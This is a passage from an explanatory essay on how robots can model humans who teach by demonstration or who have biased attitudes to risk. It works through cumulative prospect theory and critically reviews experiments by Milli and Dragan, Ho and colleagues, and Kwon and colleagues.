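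The second experiment used coloured tiles. Reaching the goal earned 10 points, and orange, purple and cyan tiles were each either safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), giving eight possible reward functions. Every participant knew which colours were safe. One group, the players, just played. The other group, the demonstrators, also knew that a learner would watch their route and then play on a new grid, and that the learner's points would be added to their own bonus. The players took efficient routes, while the demonstrators made detours across several safe colours and looped back over them. Demonstrators revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for players. The two groups scored about the same because extra steps on safe tiles didn't lose them any points.

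Looping could be mistaken for random error, so Ho and colleagues fitted two models to each of 58 participants in *Communication in Action*. One model was a literal planner with its own noise setting, and the other added a wish to inform the observer. The added terms significantly improved the fit for the demonstrators (p < 10⁻³⁹) but not for the players (p = 0.15).

### The safer mistake

A robot that can't tell whether someone is teaching will sometimes guess wrong. In the grass example, we can score each combination of what the person is doing and what the robot assumes. The score is the squared difference between the robot's probability for "allowed" and the truth (1 if allowed, 0 if not), averaged over both possibilities.

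| What the person does | What the robot expects | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Teaches | Teaching | 0 |
| Teaches | Literal behaviour | 0.06 |
| Acts literally | Literal behaviour | 0.17 |
| Acts literally | Teaching | 0.25 |

Milli and Dragan prove that this order holds, apart from possible ties, in every game where the person and the robot share one payoff, U. H₀ is the literal person, and R₀ is the robot that responds best to her. H₁ is a person who adapts to R₀ and does at least as well with it as H₀ did, and R₁ is the robot that responds best to H₁.

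1. U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because R₁ is the best response to H₁.
2. U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because H₁ does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does.
3. U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because R₀ is the best response to H₀.

Together, the last two steps show that taking a teacher literally never pays less than taking a literal person for a teacher.

A designer, however, can choose only the robot, so the proof is useful to her for comparing worst cases. Both robots do worst with the literal person, and R₀'s worst result is at least as good as R₁'s. The proof does not establish which robot does better on average. In the grass example, the robot that expects teaching has the lower average error once more than 60% of people teach. The proof also holds for any kind of irrationality in H₀, but only if R₀ is the best response to exactly that irrationality, which the designer may not know.

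Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on the coloured-tile data. Their robot began with equal probabilities for the eight reward functions, watched a route and guessed the most probable one. From most to least accurate, the results with real people were:

1. demonstrators whom the robot took literally
2. demonstrators whom it took for teachers
3. players whom it took literally
4. players whom it took for teachers

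The difference between the first and last was significant, so the safer mistake was the one the theory predicted. The difference between the top two was not significant, so expecting people to teach brought no measurable benefit, even when the experimenters had asked them to.

Part of the reason is that some of those people did not really teach. The literal model fit better for 89.7% of the players, but the teaching model fit better for only 70.0% of the demonstrators. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70% taught, the accuracy of the robot that used the teaching model fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the accuracy of the robot that used the literal model hardly changed. They also simulated people who mixed the two styles from step to step. The teaching-model robot's accuracy was 97% when everyone mixed the styles evenly and 90% when each simulated person's mixture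 was fitted to a real person. Even at 90%, it would have beaten the literal-model robot, so real demonstrators must also depart from the teaching model in other ways, which the study did not identify.

### Better prediction, worse inference

Giving the robot the better-fitting mixture of the two styles as its model of teachers did not help it infer the demonstrators' rewards more accurately.

Milli and Dragan's set of nine observations shows how this can happen. People who want A take action 1 twice and action 2 once. People who want B take action 2 twice and action 3 four times. An accurate model matches these shares exactly. A skewed model wrongly predicts that people who want B take action 2 two thirds of the time, when the true share is one third. The accurate model gives the observed actions four times the probability that the skewed model gives them. But it treats action 2 as equally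 likely under A and B, so it learns nothing from the three times that action 2 occurs, and the true wants get a combined probability of (1/2)³ = 0.125. The skewed model takes action 2 as a sign of B, which is right two times out of three, and scores 1/3 × (2/3)² = 0.148. (The paper prints the last exponent as 3, a slip that would reverse the result.)

The skewed model is better at inference because its error offsets another one. Both models start by treating A and B as equally likely, although B accounts for six of the nine observations. If they start with probabilities of one third for A and two thirds for B, the accurate model is also better at inference, by 0.148 to 0.128. The example is therefore mainly a warning that correcting one part of a robot's assumptions can expose a mistake in another, rather than a reason to prefer inaccurate models.

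Human observers seem to handle teaching better than the robot did. In *Communication in Action*, Ho and colleagues showed the recorded routes to new participants, who judged which colours were safe. Telling them that the person on the grid was trying to communicate raised the odds of a correct judgment by a factor of about 1.14, and this effect did not differ significantly between demonstrators' and players' routes. Seeing a route from an actual demonstrator had a larger effect, raising the odds by a factor of about 1.5. This fits Milli and Dragan's suggestion that designers might do better to build simple robots that people find easy to teach.

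A robot can also remain uncertain about whether a person is teaching or behaving literally. If it considers the two equally likely, she has a 1/4 probability of taking the pavement when grass is allowed, and seeing her there lowers the robot's probability that grass is allowed from 1/2 to 1/5. Seeing her cross the lawn the next day would still correct the robot's belief. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer How End-Users Teach and Learn Through Human-Robot Interaction*, pursue a related idea, in which the robot infers how each person teaches.

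### Telling a message from a bias

Communication and bias can both make people choose the directly worse action again and again. We can put them side by side by adding a teaching term to the earlier formula with a constant lean η:

log-odds of grass = η + β × (difference in reward) + β × κ × (difference in belief gained)

The last difference is how much more the grass route raises the robot's belief in the truth than the pavement route does. It is +2/3 if grass is allowed and −2/3 if grass is forbidden, so teaching pushes people who want different things in opposite directions and makes them easier to tell apart, whereas the lean η pushes them in the same direction. Real biases are often less constant than η and may grow or shrink with the stakes, but their direction doesn't depend on what an observer needs to learn.

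The teaching term is zero when nobody is watching and shrinks as the observer learns. So if the builder can see what the robot has learned, a long run of stable towers after the lesson should have ended is evidence of a bias.

A person who is teaching would also endorse her choice if someone pointed out what she gave up by making it. This is a weak test on its own, since Ruth may also stand by her certain 20 points. It helps more to ask what the robot should do when it works alone. Maya would want it to build the unstable tower, which is worth 20.2 points to her, so she does not want the robot to copy what she did, while Ruth probably does.

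### Extra care in front of a robot

Some choices are harder to interpret. A woman carrying a tray of glasses through a kitchen, where a robot is learning to help, goes the long way round a rug and keeps both hands on the tray. She may be showing the robot that glass is fragile, or she may be more careful with glass than the risk warrants. She may also be wary of the robot, which could roll into her. In that case the robot's presence raises the odds of an accident, so her detour is not a message and might not be a bias.

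The robot cannot settle this by checking how she behaves when it is away, since it only sees her when it is there. An experimenter could vary the conditions instead:

| Condition | If she is teaching | If she is overcautious with glass | If she is wary of the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot watches through a window | Long way | Long way | Short way |
| The robot is in the kitchen with its camera off, and she knows it | Short way | Long way | Long way |
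| The robot already treats glass as much too fragile, and she knows it | More casual than usual | Long way | Long way |

The last condition is the most informative because the robot already overestimates the danger. More caution would push its belief further from the truth, so a teacher should act less cautiously. Someone who is both teaching and overcautious would fall somewhere in between. Her behaviour with the camera off gives a baseline, and anything she changes when it is on may be meant as a message to the robot.

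An audience can also give people a reason to take more risks. In another task in *Communication in Action*, some tiles let a player jump over dangerous ones, but the jump could fail. A player who wants to show an observer what such a tile does might risk a jump she would otherwise avoid.

### When a robot takes a bias for a message

A robot that expects teaching assumes that the person picked her action for what it reveals, so it draws a strong conclusion from each one. With the probabilities used earlier for a communicating builder, 0.9 and 0.1, each stable tower multiplies the odds that she minds collapses by 9. If the robot assumes random error with β = 1, the factor is only about 1.7. After Ruth has built three stable towers, the robot that expects teaching is 99.9% sure that she minds collapses, and the one that assumes random error is 82% sure. Neither has learned whether she minds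 them, because she would have built the same towers either way. The robot that expects teaching will also be harder to correct, since it needs far more contrary evidence.

Mistaking a message for a bias wastes the lesson, and Maya would then have given up her 0.2 points for no benefit.

A robot that assumes literal behaviour, the safer mistake in Milli and Dragan's analysis, can still be misled by a bias missing from its model. Suppose a man keeps to the pavement out of habit, whether or not walking on the grass is allowed, and a robot starts with a probability of 1/2 that it is allowed. If the robot assumes he is teaching, it rules out "allowed" on the first day. If it assumes literal behaviour, the probability falls to 1/3 on the first day, 1/9 by the third and 1/33 by the fifth, so the robot moves toward the same unfounded conclusion more slowly. If its model includes the habit, the probability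 stays at 1/2.

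## Risk attitudes as transformed rewards and probabilities

The constant lean η describes Ruth poorly because it pushes her towards the stable tower by the same amount whatever the prizes and probabilities, and a risk attitude should depend on both. The usual remedy is to replace the expected reward in the choice rule with a different value computed from the same prizes and probabilities. Economists traditionally transform the rewards. Some researchers in finance and robotics assume pessimistic probabilities instead, and cumulative prospect theory (CPT) transforms both rewards and probabilities.

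### Bending the rewards

Expected utility theory passes each reward through a utility function u before averaging:

value = p₁u(R₁) + p₂u(R₂) + … + p_K u(R_K)

If u flattens out as rewards grow, the person is risk-averse, because each extra unit of reward adds less value than the one before. If u gets steeper, she is risk-seeking. A common choice is u(R) = R^(1−ω)/(1−ω), where ω = 0 means she cares only about expected reward, ω = 0.5 gives the square-root scale tried earlier on the towers, and higher values mean more risk aversion.

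With a single parameter, the theory is easy to fit. But it leaves the probabilities alone, and people's choices suggest that they do not. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave 156 money managers two problems about the change in the Dow Jones index by the next day's close:

| Option | Change below 30 | Change from 30 to 35 | Change above 35 | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
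| Problem 1, safe | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 | 68% |
| Problem 1, risky | $25,000 | $0 | $75,000 | 32% |
| Problem 2, safer | $0 | $25,000 | $25,000 | 23% |
| Problem 2, riskier | $0 | $0 | $75,000 | 77% |

The second problem removes $25,000 from the left-hand column of both options in the first. Under expected utility, this lowers both values by the same amount, whatever the shape of u, so nobody should switch between the safe option and the riskier one. However, 53% of the managers took the safe option in the first problem and the riskier one in the second. Among 98 Stanford students betting on a football game, 46% made the equivalent switch. The chance of getting nothing seems to matter more when the alternative is certain than when both options may pay nothing.

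### Preparing for the worst

A second approach keeps the rewards as they are and has the person doubt the probabilities. Majumdar, Singh and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, model a person who minimises a coherent risk measure, a number for how bad an uncertain cost is. It has to satisfy four axioms:

1. A cost that is never higher than another, whatever happens, is no riskier.
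2. Adding a fixed cost raises the risk by exactly that cost.
3. Multiplying every cost by a positive number multiplies the risk by the same number.
4. The risk of two costs together is at most the sum of their separate risks, so spreading one's bets never hurts.

A theorem from mathematical finance shows that a person using such a measure must evaluate each option by its highest expected cost across a set of probability distributions, called the risk envelope. In terms of rewards, she uses the option's lowest expected reward across the set.

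Suppose a tower-builder has seen the unstable tower stand one time in five, but thinks the true chance could be anywhere from 15% to 25%. She values the tower by its worst case, 0.15 × 105 = 15.75 points, so she takes the certain 20. She would do the same for any worst-case chance below 20/105, or about 19%, so even slight doubt is enough to change her choice. She is risk-neutral if the envelope contains only the true probabilities, and she values the unstable tower at zero if it contains every possible distribution.

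This approach also covers cases where nobody knows the probabilities. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls and another holds an unknown mix. Most people prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single guess about the second urn's mix explains that preference, but it makes sense if people consider a set of possible mixes and judge each bet by the worst one. The worst mix for red and the worst mix for black both give less than an even chance of winning.

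To infer the envelope, Majumdar's team start with all distributions and remove those inconsistent with each observed action. They tested the method on ten people who steered a car close behind an erratic leader in a driving game. Some participants dropped back just before each of the leader's random manoeuvres, while others stayed close and ignored the small chance of sudden braking. With one minute of training data per person, the method predicted following distance better than a risk-neutral model for eight of the ten, by up to about 30%. For one participant the error rose from 5.6 to 11.6 because the inferred envelope covered nearly every distribution. The method also cannot restore distributions it has removed, so it performs poorly when a driver changes style partway through.

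The main limitation is that this builder can only be cautious. As long as her envelope includes the true probabilities, the worst case is never better than the true average, so she will never pay more for a lottery ticket than its expected prize, although many people do.

### Cumulative prospect theory, step by step

Tversky and Kahneman built CPT to describe cautious and reckless choices with the same parameters. They estimated the parameters from the choices of 25 graduate students, who attended three one-hour sessions and chose repeatedly between a gamble and a range of sure amounts. The point where a student switched between the two gave the gamble's cash equivalent, the sure amount she valued as much as the gamble. The median estimates were α = 0.88, λ = 2.25, γ = 0.61 and δ = 0.69.

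The calculation begins with a reference point, often what the person has now, which divides outcomes into gains and losses. In one problem, students compared an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50 with an even chance of losing $50 or winning some larger amount. To accept the extra $30 of possible loss, they required an extra $62 of possible gain. When the experimenters raised every fixed amount by $70, so that no loss was possible, students required only $29 more in the better outcome to accept $30 less in the worse one. A coherent risk measure cannot reproduce this change, because its second axiom implies that adding the same amount to every outcome leaves the preference unchanged.

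Next, a value function converts each gain or loss x into a subjective value:

v(x) = x^α if x ≥ 0

v(x) = −λ(−x)^α if x < 0

Many papers call the exponent for losses β, but its median was also 0.88, so α stands for both here. Because α is below 1, each additional dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before. A gain of $100 has a value of 57.5, and a gain of $200 has a value of 105.9, less than twice as much. Because λ is above 1, a loss counts for more than an equal gain, and a loss of $100 has a value of −129.5.

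The third step is to transform the probabilities. For gains the weighting function is

w⁺(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

and for losses w⁻(p) has the same form with δ in place of γ. With γ = 0.61, a 1% chance of a gain becomes 0.06, a 50% chance becomes 0.42 and a 99% chance becomes 0.91. The function overweights chances below about 34% and underweights those above. It is steepest near 0 and 1, so going from 99% to certainty matters far more than going from 50% to 51%. This is how CPT accounts for the money managers.

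With only one possible gain, the transformed probability is the decision weight. With several, transforming each probability separately leads to absurd results. Suppose one ticket gives a 10% chance of $100, and a plainly worse one gives a 5% chance of $100 and a 5% chance of $99. Because w⁺(0.05) is 0.132 and w⁺(0.10) is only 0.186, the two 5% chances together get more weight than the single 10% chance, and the worse ticket gets the higher value. The original prospect theory of 1979 avoided this by assuming that people discard obviously inferior options before evaluating the rest.

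CPT ranks the outcomes instead. The decision weight of a gain is w⁺(chance of doing at least this well) minus w⁺(chance of doing strictly better). Losses work the same way from the bottom, with w⁻ and the chance of doing at least this badly. On the ticket above, the $100 prize gets 0.132 and the $99 prize gets 0.186 − 0.132 = 0.054, which puts the better ticket ahead again. (The correction has a price. People sometimes do pick an inferior option when its inferiority is hard to see, and CPT can no longer explain that.)

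The last step multiplies each value by its decision weight and adds up the results. Tversky and Kahneman illustrate the procedure with a game in which a player rolls a die, wins the number shown in dollars if it is even, and pays it if it is odd. With their median parameters:

| Outcome | Probability | Decision weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −$5 | 0.167 | 0.231 | −9.27 | −2.14 |
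| −$3 | 0.167 | 0.119 | −5.92 | −0.70 |
| −$1 | 0.167 | 0.105 | −2.25 | −0.24 |
| $2 | 0.167 | 0.085 | 1.84 | 0.16 |
| $4 | 0.167 | 0.097 | 3.39 | 0.33 |
| $6 | 0.167 | 0.239 | 4.84 | 1.16 |

The total is about −1.44, so the player turns down a game that would earn her 50 cents on average. All six outcomes are equally likely, but the largest loss and the largest gain get by far the most weight. The weights add up to 0.87 rather than 1, which can happen when gains and losses go through different functions. Kwon and colleagues rescale the weights to add up to 1 in their version for robots. The weights already add up to 1 when every outcome is a gain, as in the tower task.

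Each parameter is a separate median, so together they may not describe any actual person. They also fit mixed gambles less well than one might expect. The median student would accept an even chance of losing $100 only if the possible gain was at least $202, whereas the formula with the median parameters predicts about $274. The shape of the weighting function is also a modelling choice. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a function by the economist Drazen Prelec, which at the same γ gives an 80% chance a weight of 0.67 rather than 0.61.

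### Two gambles

Kwon and colleagues introduce the subject with a choice between a certain $100 and an 80% chance of $130. Here it is next to the two towers, with the reference point at zero:

| Option | Expected reward | Value with bent rewards only | Full CPT value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 for certain | 100 | 57.5 | 57.5 |
| 130 at 80% | 104 | 58.0 | 44.0 |
| Stable tower, 20 for certain | 20 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
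| Unstable tower, 105 at 20% | 21 | 12.0 | 15.7 |

CPT predicts that people take the certain $100, as they tend to do. The main reason is that CPT gives an 80% chance a weight of only 0.61. Transforming the rewards contributes little, since on its own it leaves the gamble slightly better than the certain $100. With both transformations, the gamble is worth about as much as a certain $74.

For the towers, CPT predicts the risky choice. The transformed rewards alone would favour the stable tower, but the weighting function raises the 20% probability to 0.26, which reverses the order. To someone with the median parameters, the unstable tower is worth about 22.8 certain points, more than its expected reward of 21.

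The same person, with the same four numbers, is risk-averse in one choice and risk-seeking in the other. For a gamble that pays either a single prize or nothing, the median parameters imply risk seeking when the chance of winning is below about 24% and risk aversion above that. The size of the prize doesn't matter, because multiplying all the amounts by a constant multiplies both cash values by the same constant.

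In the laboratory, people built the stable tower three times out of four. This rules out only this set of parameters with this reference point, not CPT itself. If γ is 1, the probabilities stay as they are and the stable tower has the higher value, 14.0 compared with 12.0. It also has the higher value if the builder regards the 20 points as already hers. A collapse is then a loss of 20 and success a gain of 85, so the unstable tower has a value of about −8.0, compared with 0 for the stable one. Kwon and colleagues fitted the parameters to the choices they observed rather than using the 1992 medians, so their model could predict the stable tower.

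This flexibility is also a weakness, because a modeller who chooses the reference point after seeing the data can explain a choice of either tower. Tversky and Kahneman concede that there is no formal theory of how people frame a problem, so CPT does not determine whether a builder's reference point is 0 or 20.

### The fourfold pattern

"People are risk-averse" is therefore not what CPT predicts. The theory predicts four attitudes, which depend on whether the outcome is a gain or a loss and on how likely it is. The 1992 experiment has an example of each:

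| Gamble | Expected amount | Median cash equivalent | CPT with median parameters | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% chance of winning $100 | $95 | $78 | $77 | Risk-averse |
| 5% chance of winning $100 | $5 | $14 | $10 | Risk-seeking |
| 95% chance of losing $100 | −$95 | −$84 | −$83 | Risk-seeking |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | −$5 | −$8 | −$8 | Risk-averse |

The second row explains why people buy lottery tickets, and the fourth explains why they buy insurance. In the third row, people would rather gamble than accept a sure loss of $90, because they might lose nothing. The weighting function produces all four attitudes. The curve of the value function strengthens the attitudes towards likely outcomes and weakens those towards unlikely ones. Loss aversion doesn't affect these choices, because λ multiplies both sides when a person compares two losses. It does affect mixed gambles such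 as the die game.

The pattern held within individuals, with 22 of the 25 students showing all four attitudes. For gains with a chance of at least 50%, 88% of choices were risk-averse. For gains with a chance of at most 10%, 78% were risk-seeking. But a student's caution about likely gains barely predicted her caution about unlikely losses (the average correlation was 0.05), and Tversky and Kahneman conclude that there is no general trait of risk aversion. A robot that sees someone act cautiously with one kind of gamble may therefore be badly wrong if it expects her to be cautious with another.

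The students received a flat fee and did not play their gambles, so real money might have changed the result. Tversky and Kahneman point to an experiment by Kachelmeier and Shehata in Beijing, where students could earn about three times their normal monthly income in a session. Even at the highest stakes, they valued a 5% chance of a prize at three times its expected value. But they showed little risk aversion for moderate and high chances of winning, so the experiment supports risk seeking at low probabilities much better than risk aversion at higher ones. Tversky and Kahneman attribute the difference to the use of selling prices, which people usually set higher than the amounts their choices imply.

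A later survey is harder to reconcile with the pattern. In *People's perception of others' risk preferences*, Liu, Ullman and McCoy (2019) asked 172 people to compare a certain $100 with various hypothetical lotteries on a scale from 1 ("$100 is a lot better") to 5 ("lottery is a lot better"). The median parameters favor a 10% chance of $1,000, giving it a value of 81 against 57.5 for the certain $100, but participants clearly preferred the $100, with an average rating of 1.67. Larger prizes may be part of the reason, because Tversky and Kahneman expect risk seeking at low probabilities only when the outcomes are not extreme. There are signs of a limit in their own data, where the median student valued a 10% chance of $200 at exactly $20, its expected value, while the formula gives about $30.

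For probabilities around the towers' 20%, CPT predicts a nearly neutral risk attitude, which differences between people or procedures can easily shift toward risk aversion or risk seeking. We can be more confident in CPT's prediction for the $130 gamble.

Tversky and Kahneman offer CPT as a description of choices, not as advice, so it leaves open whether any of these attitudes is a mistake. They also doubt that its details are accurate, since decision weights may change with the number and spacing of the outcomes.

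### Bias inside, noise outside

The theory so far predicts one choice with certainty, but people are inconsistent. When the students in the 1992 experiment evaluated the same gamble in different sessions, their answers had an average correlation of only 0.55. Kwon and colleagues therefore replaced the expected reward in the noisy rational formula with the CPT value V(a).

The value now includes the bias, through α, λ, γ and δ, while β represents random error separately. At β = 0.1, the formula predicts that she takes the certain $100 over the $130 gamble 79% of the time. No noisy rational model that uses expected rewards can predict more than 50%, because the gamble is worth $4 more on average. The values are no longer in dollars or points, so a β fitted to expected rewards cannot be reused unchanged.

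Tung and colleagues use the same arrangement but subtract an explicit reference point r from each reward before transforming it. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) combines this approach with the pessimistic one, using coherent risk measures with a value function based on prospect theory.

If someone is watching, the modeller can add the communicative term from before. As an illustration of how the three kinds of departure fit together, and not a model that anyone has tested on people:

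P(a) ∝ exp(β × [V(a) + κ × G(a)])

where G(a) is how much the action raises the observer's belief in what the person really wants. Suppose Maya has the median CPT parameters and minds a collapse as much as losing one point. The stable tower has a value of 13.96 and the unstable one 14.16. Alone, with β = 1, she builds the stable tower 45% of the time. With the robot watching, the stable tower raises its belief in the truth by about 0.2 more than the unstable one does. At κ = 5 this is worth almost a full unit of value, and she builds the stable tower 69% of the time.

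Changing the prizes and probabilities would change V as cumulative prospect theory (CPT) specifies, whereas sending the robot away would remove only the κ term.

### When more caution predicts more gambling

Including a risk attitude in a noisy choice rule can cause a problem. In *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, a working paper later published in the *Journal of Political Economy*, Apesteguia and Ballester (2015) consider a choice between a certain $5 and a gamble that pays $60 with a probability of 10% and $1 otherwise. They use the utility function with parameter ω from above. A person prefers the gamble when ω is below 0.19 and the $5 when it is above. A sensible model should have her gamble less often the more risk-averse she is.

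With the standard noisy rule and β = 1, the prediction goes the wrong way after a point:

| Risk aversion ω | Predicted share choosing the gamble |
|---|---|
| 0 | 87% |
| 0.19 | about 50% |
| 0.75 | 22% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 5 | 44% |

This happens because a higher ω also compresses the utility scale. The utility of the $5 exceeds that of the gamble by 1.27 at ω = 0.75, but by only 0.22 at ω = 5. The person with ω = 5 would need a much better chance of winning to take the gamble, and in that sense she prefers the safe option more strongly. But the choice rule depends only on β times the gap in utility, so it predicts near-indifference when the gap is small.

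An analyst who fits such a model can go wrong in two ways. If someone gambles a third of the time, her ω could be about 0.32 or 2, and the analyst cannot tell which from this choice alone. If someone never gambles and β is held at 1, the analyst will estimate her ω at about 0.75, however risk-averse she is. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the problem affects every pair of gambles in which one is riskier than the other, for the two most common families of utility function and for any independent noise added to the utilities. Larger payoffs make it worse, because the turning point moves down towards the level at which the two options are equally good.

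The choice of rule can considerably change estimates from real data. For 253 people in an earlier experiment, the average estimated ω was 0.66 with the standard rule and 0.75 with one that avoids the problem. For the most risk-averse participants, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87.

CPT has the same defect when it is used in a noisy rule. If we lower α from 0.88 to 0.5 in the $130 gamble and keep γ at 0.61, the gamble's cash equivalent falls from $74 to $48, so the person is more cautious. At β = 0.1, however, the predicted probability that she gambles rises from 21% to 42%. A robot that treated a low fitted α as a sign of caution, without accounting for β, could predict the wrong behaviour.

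Apesteguia and Ballester recommend fixing this by putting the noise on the risk attitude itself. The person's ω varies from one moment to the next, and she gambles whenever it is below 0.19. Raising her average ω then always makes gambling rarer. But she prefers a certain $5 to a certain $4 whatever her ω is, so the model gives her no chance of picking the $4 by mistake. Allowing for such mistakes requires a second source of noise. For choices between a gamble and a sure amount, a simpler fix is to convert each value into its cash equivalent before multiplying by β. In the example above, the gap then grows from $26 to $52 as α falls, and the predicted share of gambles goes down as it should.

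## Tests in which robots predict people who face risk

Kwon and colleagues gave robots the model just described, with a CPT value inside a noisy choice rule, and compared it with the noisy rational model in four studies with people. One study used a yellow light, two used the towers (first online, then with a robot arm) and one used a pair of mazes. The CPT model scored better in all four, but the researchers calculated most of the scores on the same choices they had used to fit the models.

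### Stopping at a yellow light

The first study uses the earlier example of an autonomous car turning across oncoming traffic. Thirty people recruited online imagined being the oncoming driver, on the way to return a rental car. If they accelerated and the light turned red, they would get a $500 ticket. If they stopped, they would return the car late and pay a fee. The light turned red either 5% of the time, which made accelerating the better choice, or 95% of the time, which made stopping better. Some questions gave the probability, others gave a count (for example, 19 of 380 earlier cars that had accelerated met a red light), and a third set gave no odds. Participants answered first with an eight-second limit and then without one.

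Kwon and colleagues report that between 55% and 80% of drivers stopped, depending on the situation. Stopping was correct at 95% and wrong at 5%, so a good model had to predict that most drivers would choose correctly in the first case and wrongly in the second. The researchers scored each model by the logarithm of its divergence from the real shares, so lower is better. CPT averaged −5.7 and the noisy rational model −3.3. The two were about equally accurate at 95% (p = 0.67), so nearly all of the difference came from the 5% case. Their scores in that case differed by about 4.8, which means CPT's divergence was typically around 120 times smaller than the noisy rational model's.

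The drivers understood the task, since they chose optimally 93% of the time when the options were far apart in value. Their systematic errors appeared when the options were close in value.

The fitted CPT model attributes the stopping to an exaggerated chance of a red light and an exaggerated cost of the ticket. This agrees with the median CPT parameters published in 1992. A 5% chance of a $500 ticket costs $25 on average, but a driver with those parameters would pay up to about $41 to avoid it. She therefore stops when the late fee is between $25 and $41.

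A simpler explanation for the survey answers is that people may stop at yellow lights out of habit, or because they think it dangerous not to. If the late fee was the same at both risk levels, raising the average cost of accelerating from $25 to $475 changed the share who stopped by at most 25 percentage points, and people with these motives would answer in much the same way. If the fee was instead set close to the average ticket at each level, the median parameters fit the 95% case poorly. They imply that a driver would gamble rather than pay a certain fee of more than $416, yet most drivers stopped.

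If the waiting car expects the driver to accelerate and she stops, it loses a few seconds, but if it expects her to stop and she accelerates, the cars may collide. The Stanford AI Lab post opens with the dangerous case, a risk-seeking driver who tries to make the light although stopping is better, but the survey found the opposite. Kwon and colleagues covered reckless drivers only with hypothetical data, in which they set the share of people who accelerate in the 95% case. CPT could match these shares, while the noisy rational model could not once most of the hypothetical drivers accelerated.

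### The towers, on video and with a robot arm

In the online tower study, 50 people read how many points each tower earned and then watched videos of people building them with the robot. All five stable towers stood, as did one of the five unstable towers. Each participant then chose a tower, and 84% (42 people) chose the stable one. If each had chosen by tossing a fair coin, the chance of at least 42 choosing the stable tower would be less than one in a million, so this preference is much better established than the one in the laboratory.

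CPT scored −8.7 here, and the noisy rational model scored −1.3. The one-half bound almost entirely explains the noisy rational model's score, because a 50/50 prediction diverges from the real share of 84% by 0.25 nats, and the natural logarithm of 0.25 is about −1.4.

The laboratory study tested whether better prediction helps a robot work with someone. Ten members of Stanford University, six of whom had worked with this robot before, stacked cups alongside its arm. They had ten practice rounds, in which the robot used each model half the time. They then built one tower with the robot using each model, in an order that varied between participants.

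The noisy rational robot predicted that people would build the unstable tower and reached for the cup that suited that prediction. Because people built the stable tower in 75% of trials, person and robot often reached for the same cup, and the robot had to back out and replan. The CPT robot predicted the stable tower and usually stayed out of the person's way. Teams finished sooner with the CPT robot (t(9) = 2.89, p < 0.05), and its arm travelled a shorter distance. The paper also reports p < 0.05 for distance, but t(9) = 2.24 gives p = 0.052 in an ordinary two-sided test. Kwon and colleagues treat the shorter path as a sign of safety because the arm travels further when it has to replan, but this measure is indirect and doesn't count collisions or near misses.

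Participants felt they worked more efficiently with the CPT robot. They also tended to prefer it, though this difference was not quite significant. The other four ratings did not differ significantly. One participant complained that the other version "tried to pick up the cup I wanted to grab".

This experiment is good evidence that correctly guessing what a partner will do saves time, but much weaker evidence that the guess has to come from CPT. A robot with no theory of risk, programmed to expect whichever tower most people had built before, would have reached for the same cups. CPT would be useful if the prizes or the odds changed and the robot had to predict choices it had never seen.

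### How much the scores prove

For the driving survey and the towers, Kwon and colleagues fitted each model to the shares of people who chose each action, then measured how closely it reproduced those same shares. The noisy rational model has one free parameter. Their version of CPT has six: β, separate curvatures for gains and losses, λ, γ and δ. Six adjustable numbers can easily reproduce a single percentage. The researchers acknowledge the risk of overfitting but note that they fitted both models to the same amount of data. This makes the comparison even-handed but doesn't remove the more flexible model's advantage.

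The driving survey could have been a stricter test of CPT itself if the researchers had fitted the parameters at one risk level and used them to predict answers at the other. The same people answered at both levels, and CPT's main attraction is that one set of parameters can cover several kinds of gamble. But the fitted curves distort rewards and probabilities noticeably at 5% and hardly at all at 95%, so the researchers seem to have fitted the levels separately.

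We estimate that CPT's lead over the 50/50 prediction in the online tower study would shrink from a factor of about 1,600 to about 13 with new people. A score of −8.7 means that the fitted model typically came within one percentage point of the observed 84%, but a share based on 50 people is itself uncertain by about five points. If a model matched the first 50 people perfectly and then had to predict another 50 from the same population, its average divergence would be about 1/50, or 0.02 nats, and the logarithm of that is −3.9. The 50/50 prediction would still score about −1.3. A factor of 13 is still large, but any model that can predict a majority for the stable tower would share this advantage.

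The p-values for these scores also show only that the two fitted models differ, not how reliably the difference would recur with other people. For each model, the researchers drew 30 sets of plausible parameters and treated each set as one observation. In the online tower study the test statistic is t(29), although 50 people took part. In the driving survey it is t(239), which matches 30 sets in each of eight situations. Drawing more sets would make the p-values smaller without adding any participants.

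The one-point difference between the towers is also so small that a slight curvature in how people value rewards is enough to explain the choice, so the result cannot single out CPT as the explanation. People may also have disliked watching cups fall, or may not have thought one extra point was worth the trouble.

In all these studies, the experimenters gave the models the true rewards and probabilities. Outside the experiments, a robot would have to estimate them. Kwon and colleagues suggest that it could learn from earlier attempts how often a tower falls. This approach seems reasonable for cups but harder to apply to collisions.

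### A test on new choices

The maze study in the paper's appendix avoids the main problem. Seventeen people each played two games. Each game showed them two grids with the same walls but different rewards, and they knew there was a 95% chance that they were in the first grid and a 5% chance that they were in the second. They had two minutes to choose a route to one of two goals. The researchers fitted both models to each person's route through one maze and used them to predict that person's route through the other. CPT gave the new routes a higher probability overall than the other model did (p < 0.05), and this time the test compared people.

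The test across two mazes is the paper's best evidence for CPT as a predictor, because extra parameters that only fit the noise in one maze should worsen predictions in the next. The study is small, though. Both mazes used the same probabilities, 95% and 5%, so it does not show whether the parameters carry over to other odds.

Most players in the test maze took a risk at one junction and avoided one at another. At the first, 12 of the 17 players chose a 5% chance of 25 points, averaging 1.25, over a certain 2. At the second, 15 of the 17 chose a nearly certain 0.9 over an option that gave 1.6 but carried a 5% chance of losing 10, even though that option averaged about 1.1. A robot that expected everyone to play safe would have been wrong about most players at the first junction. When the two junctions are considered on their own, the median CPT parameters predict the majority choice at both.

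For the towers, the same parameters predict the wrong choice, and the studies differ in how people learned the odds:

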